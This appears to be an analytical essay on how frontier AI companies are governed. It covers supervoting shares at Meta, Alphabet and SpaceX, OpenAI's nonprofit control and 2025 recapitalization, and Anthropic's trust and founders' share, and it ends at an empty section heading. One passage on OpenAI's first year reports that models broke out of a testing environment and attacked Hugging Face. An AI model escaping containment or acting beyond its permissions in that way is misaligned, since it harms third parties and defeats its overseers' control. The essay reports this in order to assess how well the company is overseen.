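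Dilution can take that majority away. A founder with 12 of a company's 100 shares has 120 of its 208 votes, or 57.7%. If the company sells 50 new one-vote shares, the founder owns 12 of 150 shares, or 8%, and has 120 of 258 votes, or 46.5%, so the founder loses majority control without selling any shares. This is a threat to the founders of AI companies because they need so much outside money. If the 50 new shares carried no votes, the founder would keep 57.7% of the votes.

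Bostrom's three classes of shares carry one, ten and 1,000 votes per share, so a small number of high-vote shares can greatly affect who controls the firm. He does not say how many shares each class should have, so the quantities below are invented.

| Class | Shares | Profits | Votes | Fraction of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open to everyone | 900,000 | 90% | 900,000 | 31.1% |
| B, for citizens of cooperating countries | 99,000 | 9.9% | 990,000 | 34.3% |
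| C, for founders and other key parties | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 34.6% |

No class has a majority of the votes, and any two can outvote the third. But the holders of class C would have more power than their share of the votes suggests, because a few people with many votes each are likely to vote and to agree with one another. Small shareholders often don't vote. If all of the class C votes but only half of the A and B votes were cast, class C would have 51.4% of the votes cast.

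The same thing would happen if everyone voted but the board issued another 1,000 class C shares. These would make up only 0.1% of the company's stock but raise class C's fraction of the votes to 51.4%. A charter with such powerful shares should therefore forbid the board to issue more without the other classes' consent. A ratio of ten to one is safer because nobody can gain control through such a small issue.

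### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

All three companies have shares with one vote and shares with ten, but they differ in how easily their founders could lose control.

Meta's filings from early 2025 show about 2.19 billion one-vote shares and 340 million ten-vote shares. Mark Zuckerberg held nearly all of the ten-vote shares, so he owned about 13.5% of the company but had about 61% of the votes, as the formula predicts. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, planned to issue shares with no votes so that he could give away most of his wealth and stay in control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017. Without such shares, Zuckerberg would lose his majority if he sold about a third of his stake.

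Alphabet carried out the plan that Meta dropped. In 2014, when it was still called Google, it gave shareholders one voteless share for each share they held. It has since been able to pay employees and buy companies with voteless shares. At the start of 2025, it had about 5.8 billion one-vote shares, 0.86 billion ten-vote shares and 5.5 billion voteless shares. The ten-vote shares, most of which belong to Larry Page and Sergey Brin, carried about 60% of the votes. If each voteless share had carried one vote, that would have fallen to 43%, and the founders would have lost their majority.

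SpaceX gives its founder the most protection. By SpaceX's figures, Elon Musk had about 46% of the stock after the offering and 82.4% of the votes. These totals include 1.3 billion ten-vote shares that he can already vote but has yet to earn by meeting performance and other conditions. They account for about a fifth of all votes. (The company also gives a figure of 84.4%, which counts shares he has an option to buy.)

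Holders of the ten-vote shares also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, as long as any such share exists, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive and chairman. SpaceX can issue more ten-vote shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. It also has permission to issue 10 billion non-voting shares, which would let it raise money without diluting his voting power.

Ten-vote shares become one-vote shares when their owner sells them. If Musk sold shares and SpaceX issued no new ones, he would keep a majority in general votes until his stake fell to about 12% of the stock. The threshold would be 9.1% if he held all the ten-vote shares, but other insiders have some too. He would keep the power to choose most directors until his stake fell below 4%, since that requires only a majority of the ten-vote shares.

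| Company | Controlling founder's votes | Stock needed to keep a general majority | Stock needed to choose most directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, 61% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, just over half | About 6% | About 6% |
| SpaceX | Musk, 82.4% | About 12% | Under 4% |

SpaceX has made it difficult for shareholders who cannot win a vote to put pressure on the company through lawsuits or public proposals. A shareholder who wants to sue the directors on the company's behalf must own, alone or with others, 3% of its stock, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder must have owned shares worth $1 million, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months. The shareholder must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes, which requires asking Musk.

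### Evidence on unequal votes

Founders say extra votes let them plan for the long term without worrying about each quarter's share price, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* summarizes. At a frontier AI firm, founders could use this freedom to delay a profitable model until it is safe. But the same votes would protect a founder who released a dangerous model against the wishes of every other shareholder.

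Companies with unequal votes made up 41% of American listings in 2025, up from about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to Ritter's data, which Lichtenberg reports. In Ritter's data on technology listings since 1980, companies with several share classes returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks in the three years after going public, while those with a single class returned 2.4 points less.

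These returns show that investors in such technology companies have often done well, but not that unequal votes were the reason. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes because so many investors want to buy, and those companies might have done just as well with equal votes. A few enormous successes can also raise the average sharply. If investors pay less for shares with weak voting rights, they can earn a good return even when the weak rights harm the company. And three years is a short time to judge an arrangement that may last for decades.

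Studies that follow companies for longer are less favorable to unequal votes. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely's *Sticking Around Too Long?* found that young companies with unequal votes were worth more than similar companies with equal votes and were at least as efficient. As the companies with unequal votes aged, their value fell relative to the others, and they became less innovative and productive. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste's *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* found that the initial advantage in value disappeared about six to nine years after listing.

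A founder may understand a new technology better than any shareholder, but that advantage can fade as the business changes. Founders also tend to sell shares over time, so they lose less money from their own mistakes. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel therefore argue that extra votes should expire unless the other shareholders agree to extend them. In 2018, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, supported this argument with evidence that, seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders had permanent extra votes were worth less than those whose founders' extra votes would expire. However, founders who accept an expiry date may differ from those who refuse one, so the expiry date may not explain the difference in value.

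Investors' groups have proposed a seven-year limit on extra votes, and some companies have accepted shorter ones. Groupon, the online discount company, listed in 2011 with extra votes that expired after five years. For an AI company, however, five years could be too long, because superintelligence might arrive sooner. The charter could also end the extra votes on other events, such as the founder leaving or the founder's stake falling below 10%. Only the other shareholders should be able to extend the extra votes, because otherwise the founder could use those votes to keep them.

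### Warning signs in a charter

A buyer should first check whether public shareholders could win a vote if they all agreed. At Meta and SpaceX they could not, and at Alphabet they could win only if Page and Brin disagreed with each other or sold some of their ten-vote shares. Alphabet shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but the founders can defeat the proposal each time. Buying more shares on the market doesn't help, because the founders' extra votes are not for sale there.

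Control that survives the sale of nearly all the founder's shares is a more serious problem, because the founder can then run the company without bearing much of the loss if it fails. Musk, for example, can choose most of SpaceX's directors with less than 4% of the stock. Anthropic's founders have gone further, with a fixed 50.1% of the general vote however much stock they own. Zuckerberg's position at Meta is less extreme, since he has to keep more than 9% of the company.

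None of the three companies in the table has set a date for the extra votes to expire. At SpaceX, Musk can pass ten-vote shares to family members and certain trusts, and the shares keep their extra votes. Control could therefore go to people who were not chosen by any outside shareholder and did not help build the company.

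## Keeping a nonprofit in control of the firm

A company can also place lasting control with a nonprofit, which has no shareholders or heirs. OpenAI has done this since 2019, first with a company that limited its investors' returns and since October 2025 with a more ordinary one. The nonprofit has always had the legal right to choose who runs the business, but it has had less control in practice, mainly because the business depends on investors and staff who can leave.

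### From charity to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015. Its certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2017) later sent to California's charity regulator, made it a Delaware non-stock corporation, so it had no shares. Its legal purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as quoted in *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's later restructuring.

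Donors pledged $1 billion but gave only about $130 million, far less than the cost of training large models. So in 2019 the nonprofit set up a company in which investors and employees could hold stakes. Investors bought a claim on profits but could not choose directors, because the nonprofit managed the company. The company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

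The company also capped returns, at 100 times the investment for the first investors. Suppose one of them paid $10 million for a claim on 1% of all future profits. If the company paid out $50 billion, the investor would receive $500 million, the same as with ordinary shares. A payout of $100 billion would bring the investor to the cap of $1 billion. If the company paid out $300 billion, ordinary shares would earn $3 billion, but under the cap the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $2 billion.

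The nonprofit would therefore gain from the caps only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, in which case it would receive almost all the profit. Later investors had lower caps, which OpenAI has not published in full. Press reports in 2023 said that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times after ten years.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

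Four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had full authority to do so, and their duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Reuters reported that some investors were considering a lawsuit, but their case would have been weak under the operating agreement.

Investors and employees could put more pressure on the board by threatening to move the work elsewhere than by suing. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing and had a license to much of its technology, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. If they had left, the nonprofit would have kept the model weights but lost most of the people who could improve them. The work would have continued at Microsoft, whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission.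 The board reinstated Altman, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

*Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that OpenAI has clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least that month. One failed dismissal is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The directors also made their task harder by explaining little in public and appointing two acting chief executives in three days. With clear evidence of a dangerous decision, they might have kept more staff on their side. But any board in their position would face the same threat, because employees can resign and suppliers can hire them.

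### The 2025 recapitalization

Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation run the business while a separate nonprofit funded work in health care, education and science.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object because they supervise charities. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She began a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms. California's, Rob Bonta, also investigated. Under pressure from both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. In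 a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it was complying with the law and that many of its critics' legal arguments failed when the facts were presented fairly.

The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Ordinary shares replaced the capped claims. The foundation received 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Decoder reported that Microsoft previously had a claim on about 49% of profits.

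The foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, not through its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the holder of the Class N shares can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or, except in connection with acquisitions, create new shares that vote on directors. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

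Other shareholders can remove directors too, though they cannot choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that removal takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its 26% against removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it. Shareholders could therefore punish a director they thought too cautious, but could hardly take over the board.

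Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance its public benefit against the interests of shareholders and others, but OpenAI Group's charter says they may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. However, OpenAI has not said which decisions count as safety and security issues, and it has not published a September 2024 resolution on which the committee's powers partly depend.

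The attorneys general set other conditions as well:

- Most of the company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- It must give the foundation the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what that means, the foundation's board decides.
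- Senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker Class N rights.

The company must also follow OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

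### The first year

The safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested two delays to model releases. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. This testimony counts against the claim by Public Citizen's Robert Weissman, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never imposed its values on the business. But outsiders cannot tell whether any of the committee's decisions has hurt the business, because they don't know how long the delays lasted or what they cost the company.

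A much harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents took part, and that OpenAI did not realize for a week that its models were responsible. In late June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard of these warnings.

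The attack happened during internal testing, so the power to halt a release could not have prevented it. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but it can do that well only if someone tells it what is happening inside the company. Its members are part-time directors. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no sign that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, and the foundation had no chief executive of its own.

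### What the foundation gained and gave up

OpenAI's published figure of 26% for the foundation's stake dates from the closing. In early 2026 the company raised $122 billion by selling new shares, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. If the foundation bought no shares in that round, its stake fell to about 22%, worth about $190 billion. That fits Not For Private Gain's September figure of close to $200 billion. Shares issued to employees have probably lowered the percentage a little more.

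OpenAI is now seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected. At the $1.25 trillion target, the foundation's shares would be worth about $275 billion.

The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires growth of nearly 17% a year. OpenAI has not said how many shares the foundation would get, but a tax filing valued its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

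OpenAI defends the recapitalization by pointing to these resources. It also says that the foundation still controls the company and that ordinary shares help the company raise capital and attract staff. The foundation's board approved the terms unanimously, on the advice of independent financial advisers. According to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation. It gave away only $41 million in 2025 but approved about $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026.

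Critics reply that the nonprofit gave up its most valuable asset, the right to all profits above the caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that fair compensation would have been more than half of the company.

The size of the loss depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and employees to $2 trillion in total, an invented figure, and that the nonprofit also had the 2% stake the press reported in 2023. The table ignores the warrant and later dilution.

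| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2.7 trillion | $700 billion | $702 billion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the foundation does better under the new terms until OpenAI has paid out about $2.7 trillion, and worse after that. So the recapitalization is a good deal for the public if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but a bad one if it builds AGI and captures much of the world's income, the outcome the caps were meant for. Even then, the new terms let the foundation spend money now, whereas the old right might have paid nothing for decades.

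The nonprofit also lost one of its powers over AGI. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI technologies, and Microsoft's license did not cover them. Not For Private Gain points out that the license no longer excludes AGI, so the nonprofit could no longer keep AGI off the market just by declaring that OpenAI had built it. It would have to act through the safety committee or replace the company's directors.

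The foundation's new wealth could make it less willing to do either. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant rewards speed when caution might serve the public better. The ordinary shares create a similar motive, because a delay that cuts OpenAI's value by 10% would cost the foundation about $19 billion at the early 2026 price. Anthropic's trust avoids this conflict because it has no money in the firm.

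### Tests for nonprofit control

A nonprofit can control a company only if enough of the nonprofit's directors are willing to oppose the company. OpenAI lists eight foundation directors, and all except Kolter also joined the company's board. OpenAI says this overlap avoids "fragmented governance", and it does prevent two boards from giving the company contradictory orders. But it also means the foundation's directors would mostly be judging themselves. The attorneys general required a second director to serve only on the foundation's board by late October 2026. OpenAI had not named one by September, and two directors who joined in July sit on both boards. Even after that appointment, the other directors could easily outvote the two who serve only on the foundation's board. A stronger rule would require a majority of the nonprofit's directors to have no role in the company and no business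 with it.

OpenAI Group's board can formally dismiss Altman as chief executive, and the foundation can replace that board if it refuses. But Altman sits on both boards, and the events of 2023 could happen again. For its power to dismiss him to be credible, a board needs an acting chief executive whom the staff would accept, its own lawyers and a public explanation ready on the day. It also helps if the main suppliers have agreed in advance not to recruit the staff during a dispute.

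The right to sue matters most when the nonprofit's own directors neglect the mission. Members of the public cannot sue OpenAI for that, so they depend on the attorneys general. California can enforce its agreement in a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The state can also hire experts, at the foundation's expense, to review major changes. Yet both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may have other priorities.

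Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's mission, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed the charity he had funded. He lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late, so the court never decided whether they had betrayed it. The trial made some facts public, including Kolter's account of the delayed releases. Anyone designing such a structure could give more parties, such as a panel of independent charities, the right to sue over the mission, and allow them plenty of time to file.

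A stock market listing would not in itself end the foundation's control, because its power to appoint directors does not depend on how much of the company it owns. But further dilution would make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors. If the foundation's stake fell to 15%, the holders of only about 78% of the other shares could do so. A listing would also make it much cheaper for shareholders to sue over the balance between profit and mission.

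The main danger is that new investors demand changes to the Class N shares. The foundation's board could agree, and California could not veto the decision, though its attorney general would have 21 days to review the plan and could go to court. OpenAI filed its draft listing papers confidentially in June 2026, which lets regulators comment before investors see them (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. It must publish the papers at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, and they will show whether the Class N rights and the safety committee's contract survive.

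## Letting an independent trust choose most of the directors

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and OpenAI is preparing for a similar listing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Seven founders hold a majority of the votes on nearly everything else, including the other three seats.

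### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of common stock. Holders of Classes A and N share in the profits, while the other three classes carry only voting rights.

| Class | Profits | Votes | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote | The public, founders and other investors |
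| E | None | Certain limited matters only | Employees other than the founders |
| F (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote | The founders' company, Founder LLC |
| N | Same as class A | None, unless the law requires a vote | Amazon, Google, other business partners, the Public Benefit Fund |
| T (one share) | None | Elects and removes four directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

OpenAI's Class N shares let its foundation appoint the whole board, while Anthropic's shares of the same name entitle business partners to part of the profits but not to a vote.

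Class E is the least familiar of the five. Employees use it to vote on specified protections, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). This gives staff a formal say in some disputes about control, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 could only threaten to leave.

### The founders' share

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote no matter how many other shares exist. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, each one would carry half as much of the vote, and the founders would still have 50.1%. Founders with ordinary ten-vote shares can lose voting power when their company issues new shares.

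The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since it began, and the company still calls him a co-founder, but he has no say over the share (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The members decide by majority, so any four of the seven can control the general vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

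If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A votes split 60 to 40 in favor, so do the Class F votes, and the proposal passes with 60%. But if four founders oppose it, it fails even if every Class A vote is in favor.

The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the LLC. Dina reports that the founders can also name ranked successors confidentially, so investors may not know who would replace a departing founder. Lichtenberg describes the rule as counting only the original seven toward the minimum of three. If that is right, successors could not preserve the share indefinitely.

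Public shareholders would then gain real influence over three seats, but only slowly, and the trust would keep its majority. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Large American companies have mostly abandoned such staggered boards because they make directors less responsive to shareholders.

### The gap between profits and votes

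The seven founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion in all. Lichtenberg reports that the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. The founders therefore have a claim on about 10% of the profits. Financer reports that they sold only 23.65 million shares in the offering, which hardly changes that percentage.

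Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, and each could give away 98% without losing a say over the Class F share. The founders' Class A shares carry some votes on top of the 50.1%. The last column shows the estimated total, assuming that a third of all stock is non-voting (roughly what Amazon, Google and the fund hold) and that the founders no longer vote the shares they give away.

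| | Founders' shares | Part of profits | Part of general vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the listing | 1.68 billion | 10% | 57% |
| After giving away 80% | 336 million | 2% | 52% |
| After giving away 98% | 34 million | 0.2% | 50% |

If everyone else's shares had one vote each, the founders would need about nine votes per share to get 50.1% of the vote from high-vote shares alone today, and about 49 after giving away 80% of their shares.

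The pledge is generous, but it also changes the founders' incentives. At the closing price on November 20, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on this share count. After the gifts, a mistake that destroyed a tenth of that value would cost the founders about $3 billion together and everyone else almost $148 billion, so the founders could become less careful with their investors' money. They could also become more careful with the public, because delaying a profitable model for safety reasons would cost them much less than it would today.

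In its filing, Anthropic justifies the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), another Reuters report. Investors who want faster growth cannot replace the founders' three directors or force a sale of the company.

The trust already provides much of this protection from short-term pressure, because even without the Class F share, impatient investors could elect only three of the seven directors. The need for such protection is therefore a stronger argument for the trust than for the founders' share. The share mainly gives the founders the final say over shareholder proposals, those three seats and mergers. It also stops public investors from siding with the trust against the founders in a general vote. Although the founders could use their share to oppose the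 trust, they could also use it to defend the trust if investors try to abolish it.

### How the trust could stop a dangerous release

If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a model that the trustees believed could help terrorists build a biological weapon, the trustees could not order them to stop. According to Popular AI's account of the filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. It works through the directors it chooses and the advice it gives.

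The trustees would probably take their concerns to the board's safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The trust appears to have chosen both. If all four of the trust's directors supported a delay, they could outvote the board's other three members.

If the trustees wanted to stop the release of a model, the directors might not support them, because directors have to use their own judgment and do not take instructions from the trustees. If the directors sided with management, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could halt the release or dismiss the chief executive. But the executives might be able to release the model before that happened.

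The board may not get to decide before a model is released. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such a release. OpenAI's rule is clearer because its foundation's safety committee can halt a release directly. Anthropic could match it by requiring board approval for each of its most powerful models.

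The trust also has to fill all four of its seats to hold a majority. It gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026, and Narasimhan's appointment in April gave it a majority. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), reports that the trust still had not replaced him in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have won a vote against all the trust's directors. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elected a majority.

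Filling the seat restores the majority, but Zinner notes that one of the four seats requires additional approval. If whoever gives that approval sided with the founders, the trust could freely choose only three of the seven directors.

Under Delaware law, selling the company through a merger usually requires approval from both the board and the shareholders. The trust's directors could block the sale in the board vote and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote, so a sale against the mission is less likely than if either group had sole control.

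No publicly known dispute has tested these powers against determined founders. The trust might well win a quiet disagreement, since the founders helped create it and say they share its purpose. A public fight would be harder to win, because the founders include the company's two top executives and its staff might side with them, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

### Who chooses the trustees

The trust has room for five trustees and had four in October 2026. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In its filing, Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested", which should mean that they would not lose money if a delay lowered the share price.

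The founders helped choose the first trustees. The trustees now choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit, according to Zinner. Before making an appointment, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Daniela Amodei, one of the founders. She can sit on it because Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement that such a committee be independent. The notice gives her a chance to object but not a veto.

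Letting trustees choose the trust's members, as many charities do, keeps investors out of the selection. If shareholders chose the trustees, the trust would have little independence from them. But self-appointment also means that nobody outside the trust has to approve its members. A majority could gradually fill the trust with people who think alike, or decline to renew a colleague who asks awkward questions. Frazier describes relying on five people in this way as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

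The trust's designers could reduce that risk without giving investors control. For example, universities, scientific academies or foreign charities could each nominate some of the trustees. Longer, non-renewable terms would make it easier for a trustee to disagree with the others. Neither change would require the trust to have a financial stake.

The trustees' expertise is also in dispute. The filing says the trust should include expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four current trustees made their name in AI safety research, which supports his view. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did, but he left in 2024. But the trust's main job is to choose directors, which requires good judges of people, and it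 can consult AI experts about technical questions.

Trustees can act only on what they know. The charter that loops examined before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares, which would let the trust's directors intervene. But the trustees would learn of a crisis during internal testing, like OpenAI's in July, only if staff or directors reported it.

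### Changing or ending the trust

Anthropic has always called the trust an experiment and provided ways to change it. In 2023 the company said that it expected the trustees to consent to most changes, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make changes without their consent. The Financial Times reported before the listing that the threshold was 85% of voting power.

AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies' safety practices, argued that the trust might be powerless because stockholders could vote to abolish it. It said Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, and had not published the details. The risk depends heavily on the share of votes required. A bare majority could abolish the trust after any unpopular decision, but an 85% threshold would require investors to be nearly unanimous.

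The new founders' share would change the effect of an 85% rule even if the number stayed the same. If the rule applied to the general vote, a power that once belonged to a broad group of investors would require the founders' support, since all Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the vote. The founders would need about 70% of Class A votes to reach 85%.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support. The Financial Times described a different route, so the earlier 85% figure may no longer apply. Employees often own stock and may be loyal to the people who hired them, but many joined Anthropic for its safety mission and might refuse to help weaken the trust.

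Before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported on legal scholars who considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but did not think it had resolved the conflict between mission and profit. They pointed to the investors' power to end the trust. This power can be useful, because a trust that nobody can remove might become incompetent or corrupt, and investors who can lawfully end it have less reason to force its end by withholding money. But the people with this power should not be the same people the trust is meant to restrain, and the founders' share makes that overlap harder to avoid.

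Investors and the public need the full trust agreement to judge how secure the trust is, because they cannot put much faith in a restraint without knowing who can remove it. Shortly before the public filing in October, the terms had still not been disclosed, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in a Swiss magazine. References have also been found to an unpublished voting agreement involving the trust, which could limit its choice of directors. Some confidentiality is reasonable in commercial contracts, but it is hard to see what business secret these documents would reveal.

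### Suppliers with shares and contracts

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, all in Class N shares. Seven companies bought more of these shares alongside the public offering: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic (2026) announced that they paid $83 a share for about 313 million shares, or $26 billion in total. That gave them less than 2% of the company, on top of what some already owned.

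Their contracts may give them more influence over Anthropic than such a small stake would, even with votes. Five of the seven supply chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers financing to help Anthropic pay the rent and now owns about $1 billion more of Anthropic's stock. Zinner explains that such contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent.

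Nearly half of the $26 billion came from commitments that Google and AMD had already made. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could request from Google. AMD paid $2.5 billion toward an earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. The rest of AMD's money depends on further milestones, so a board decision to slow Anthropic's expansion for safety reasons could delay it.

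Suppliers without votes can still bargain hard when Anthropic needs more computing power or cannot pay a bill. The trust's directors therefore need independent advice on the largest supply contracts, and the company needs enough cash in reserve to survive a pause.

### The Public Benefit Fund

The Public Benefit Fund also holds non-voting Class N shares. Anthropic announced in October that it would put about 5% of its stock into the fund, which can give money to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways. At the November 20 closing price, the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $75 billion.

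That makes it one of the largest pools of money for public purposes in the world, but "support the company's mission" could cover many kinds of spending. A grant to a university for independent safety research would clearly benefit the public, while one that paid for Anthropic's own products might benefit the company as much as the public. Clear limits on such spending and published accounts would help outsiders tell which grants mainly serve the public.

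If the founders keep their pledges, they will give away about 1.34 billion more shares. Together with the fund's shares, these would be worth about $195 billion at the same price, close to the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake. The OpenAI Foundation also appoints OpenAI's directors, whereas the trust that chooses Anthropic's directors owns no shares. This spares the trust a conflict of interest, but leaves it with no shares to sell if it needs to pay for its own experts and lawyers in a dispute with the company.

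## Giving the public a stake without running the firm

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation exist to benefit the public, but citizens own no part of either and have no claim on their money. American politicians of both parties, and some of the AI companies, have proposed giving the public a more direct stake. In most versions, the government or a public fund would hold shares and pass on the income, while private owners kept the rest of the company. The proposals differ in how the government gets the shares, whether it can vote them, who manages them and who receives the income.

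### Ways to acquire the shares

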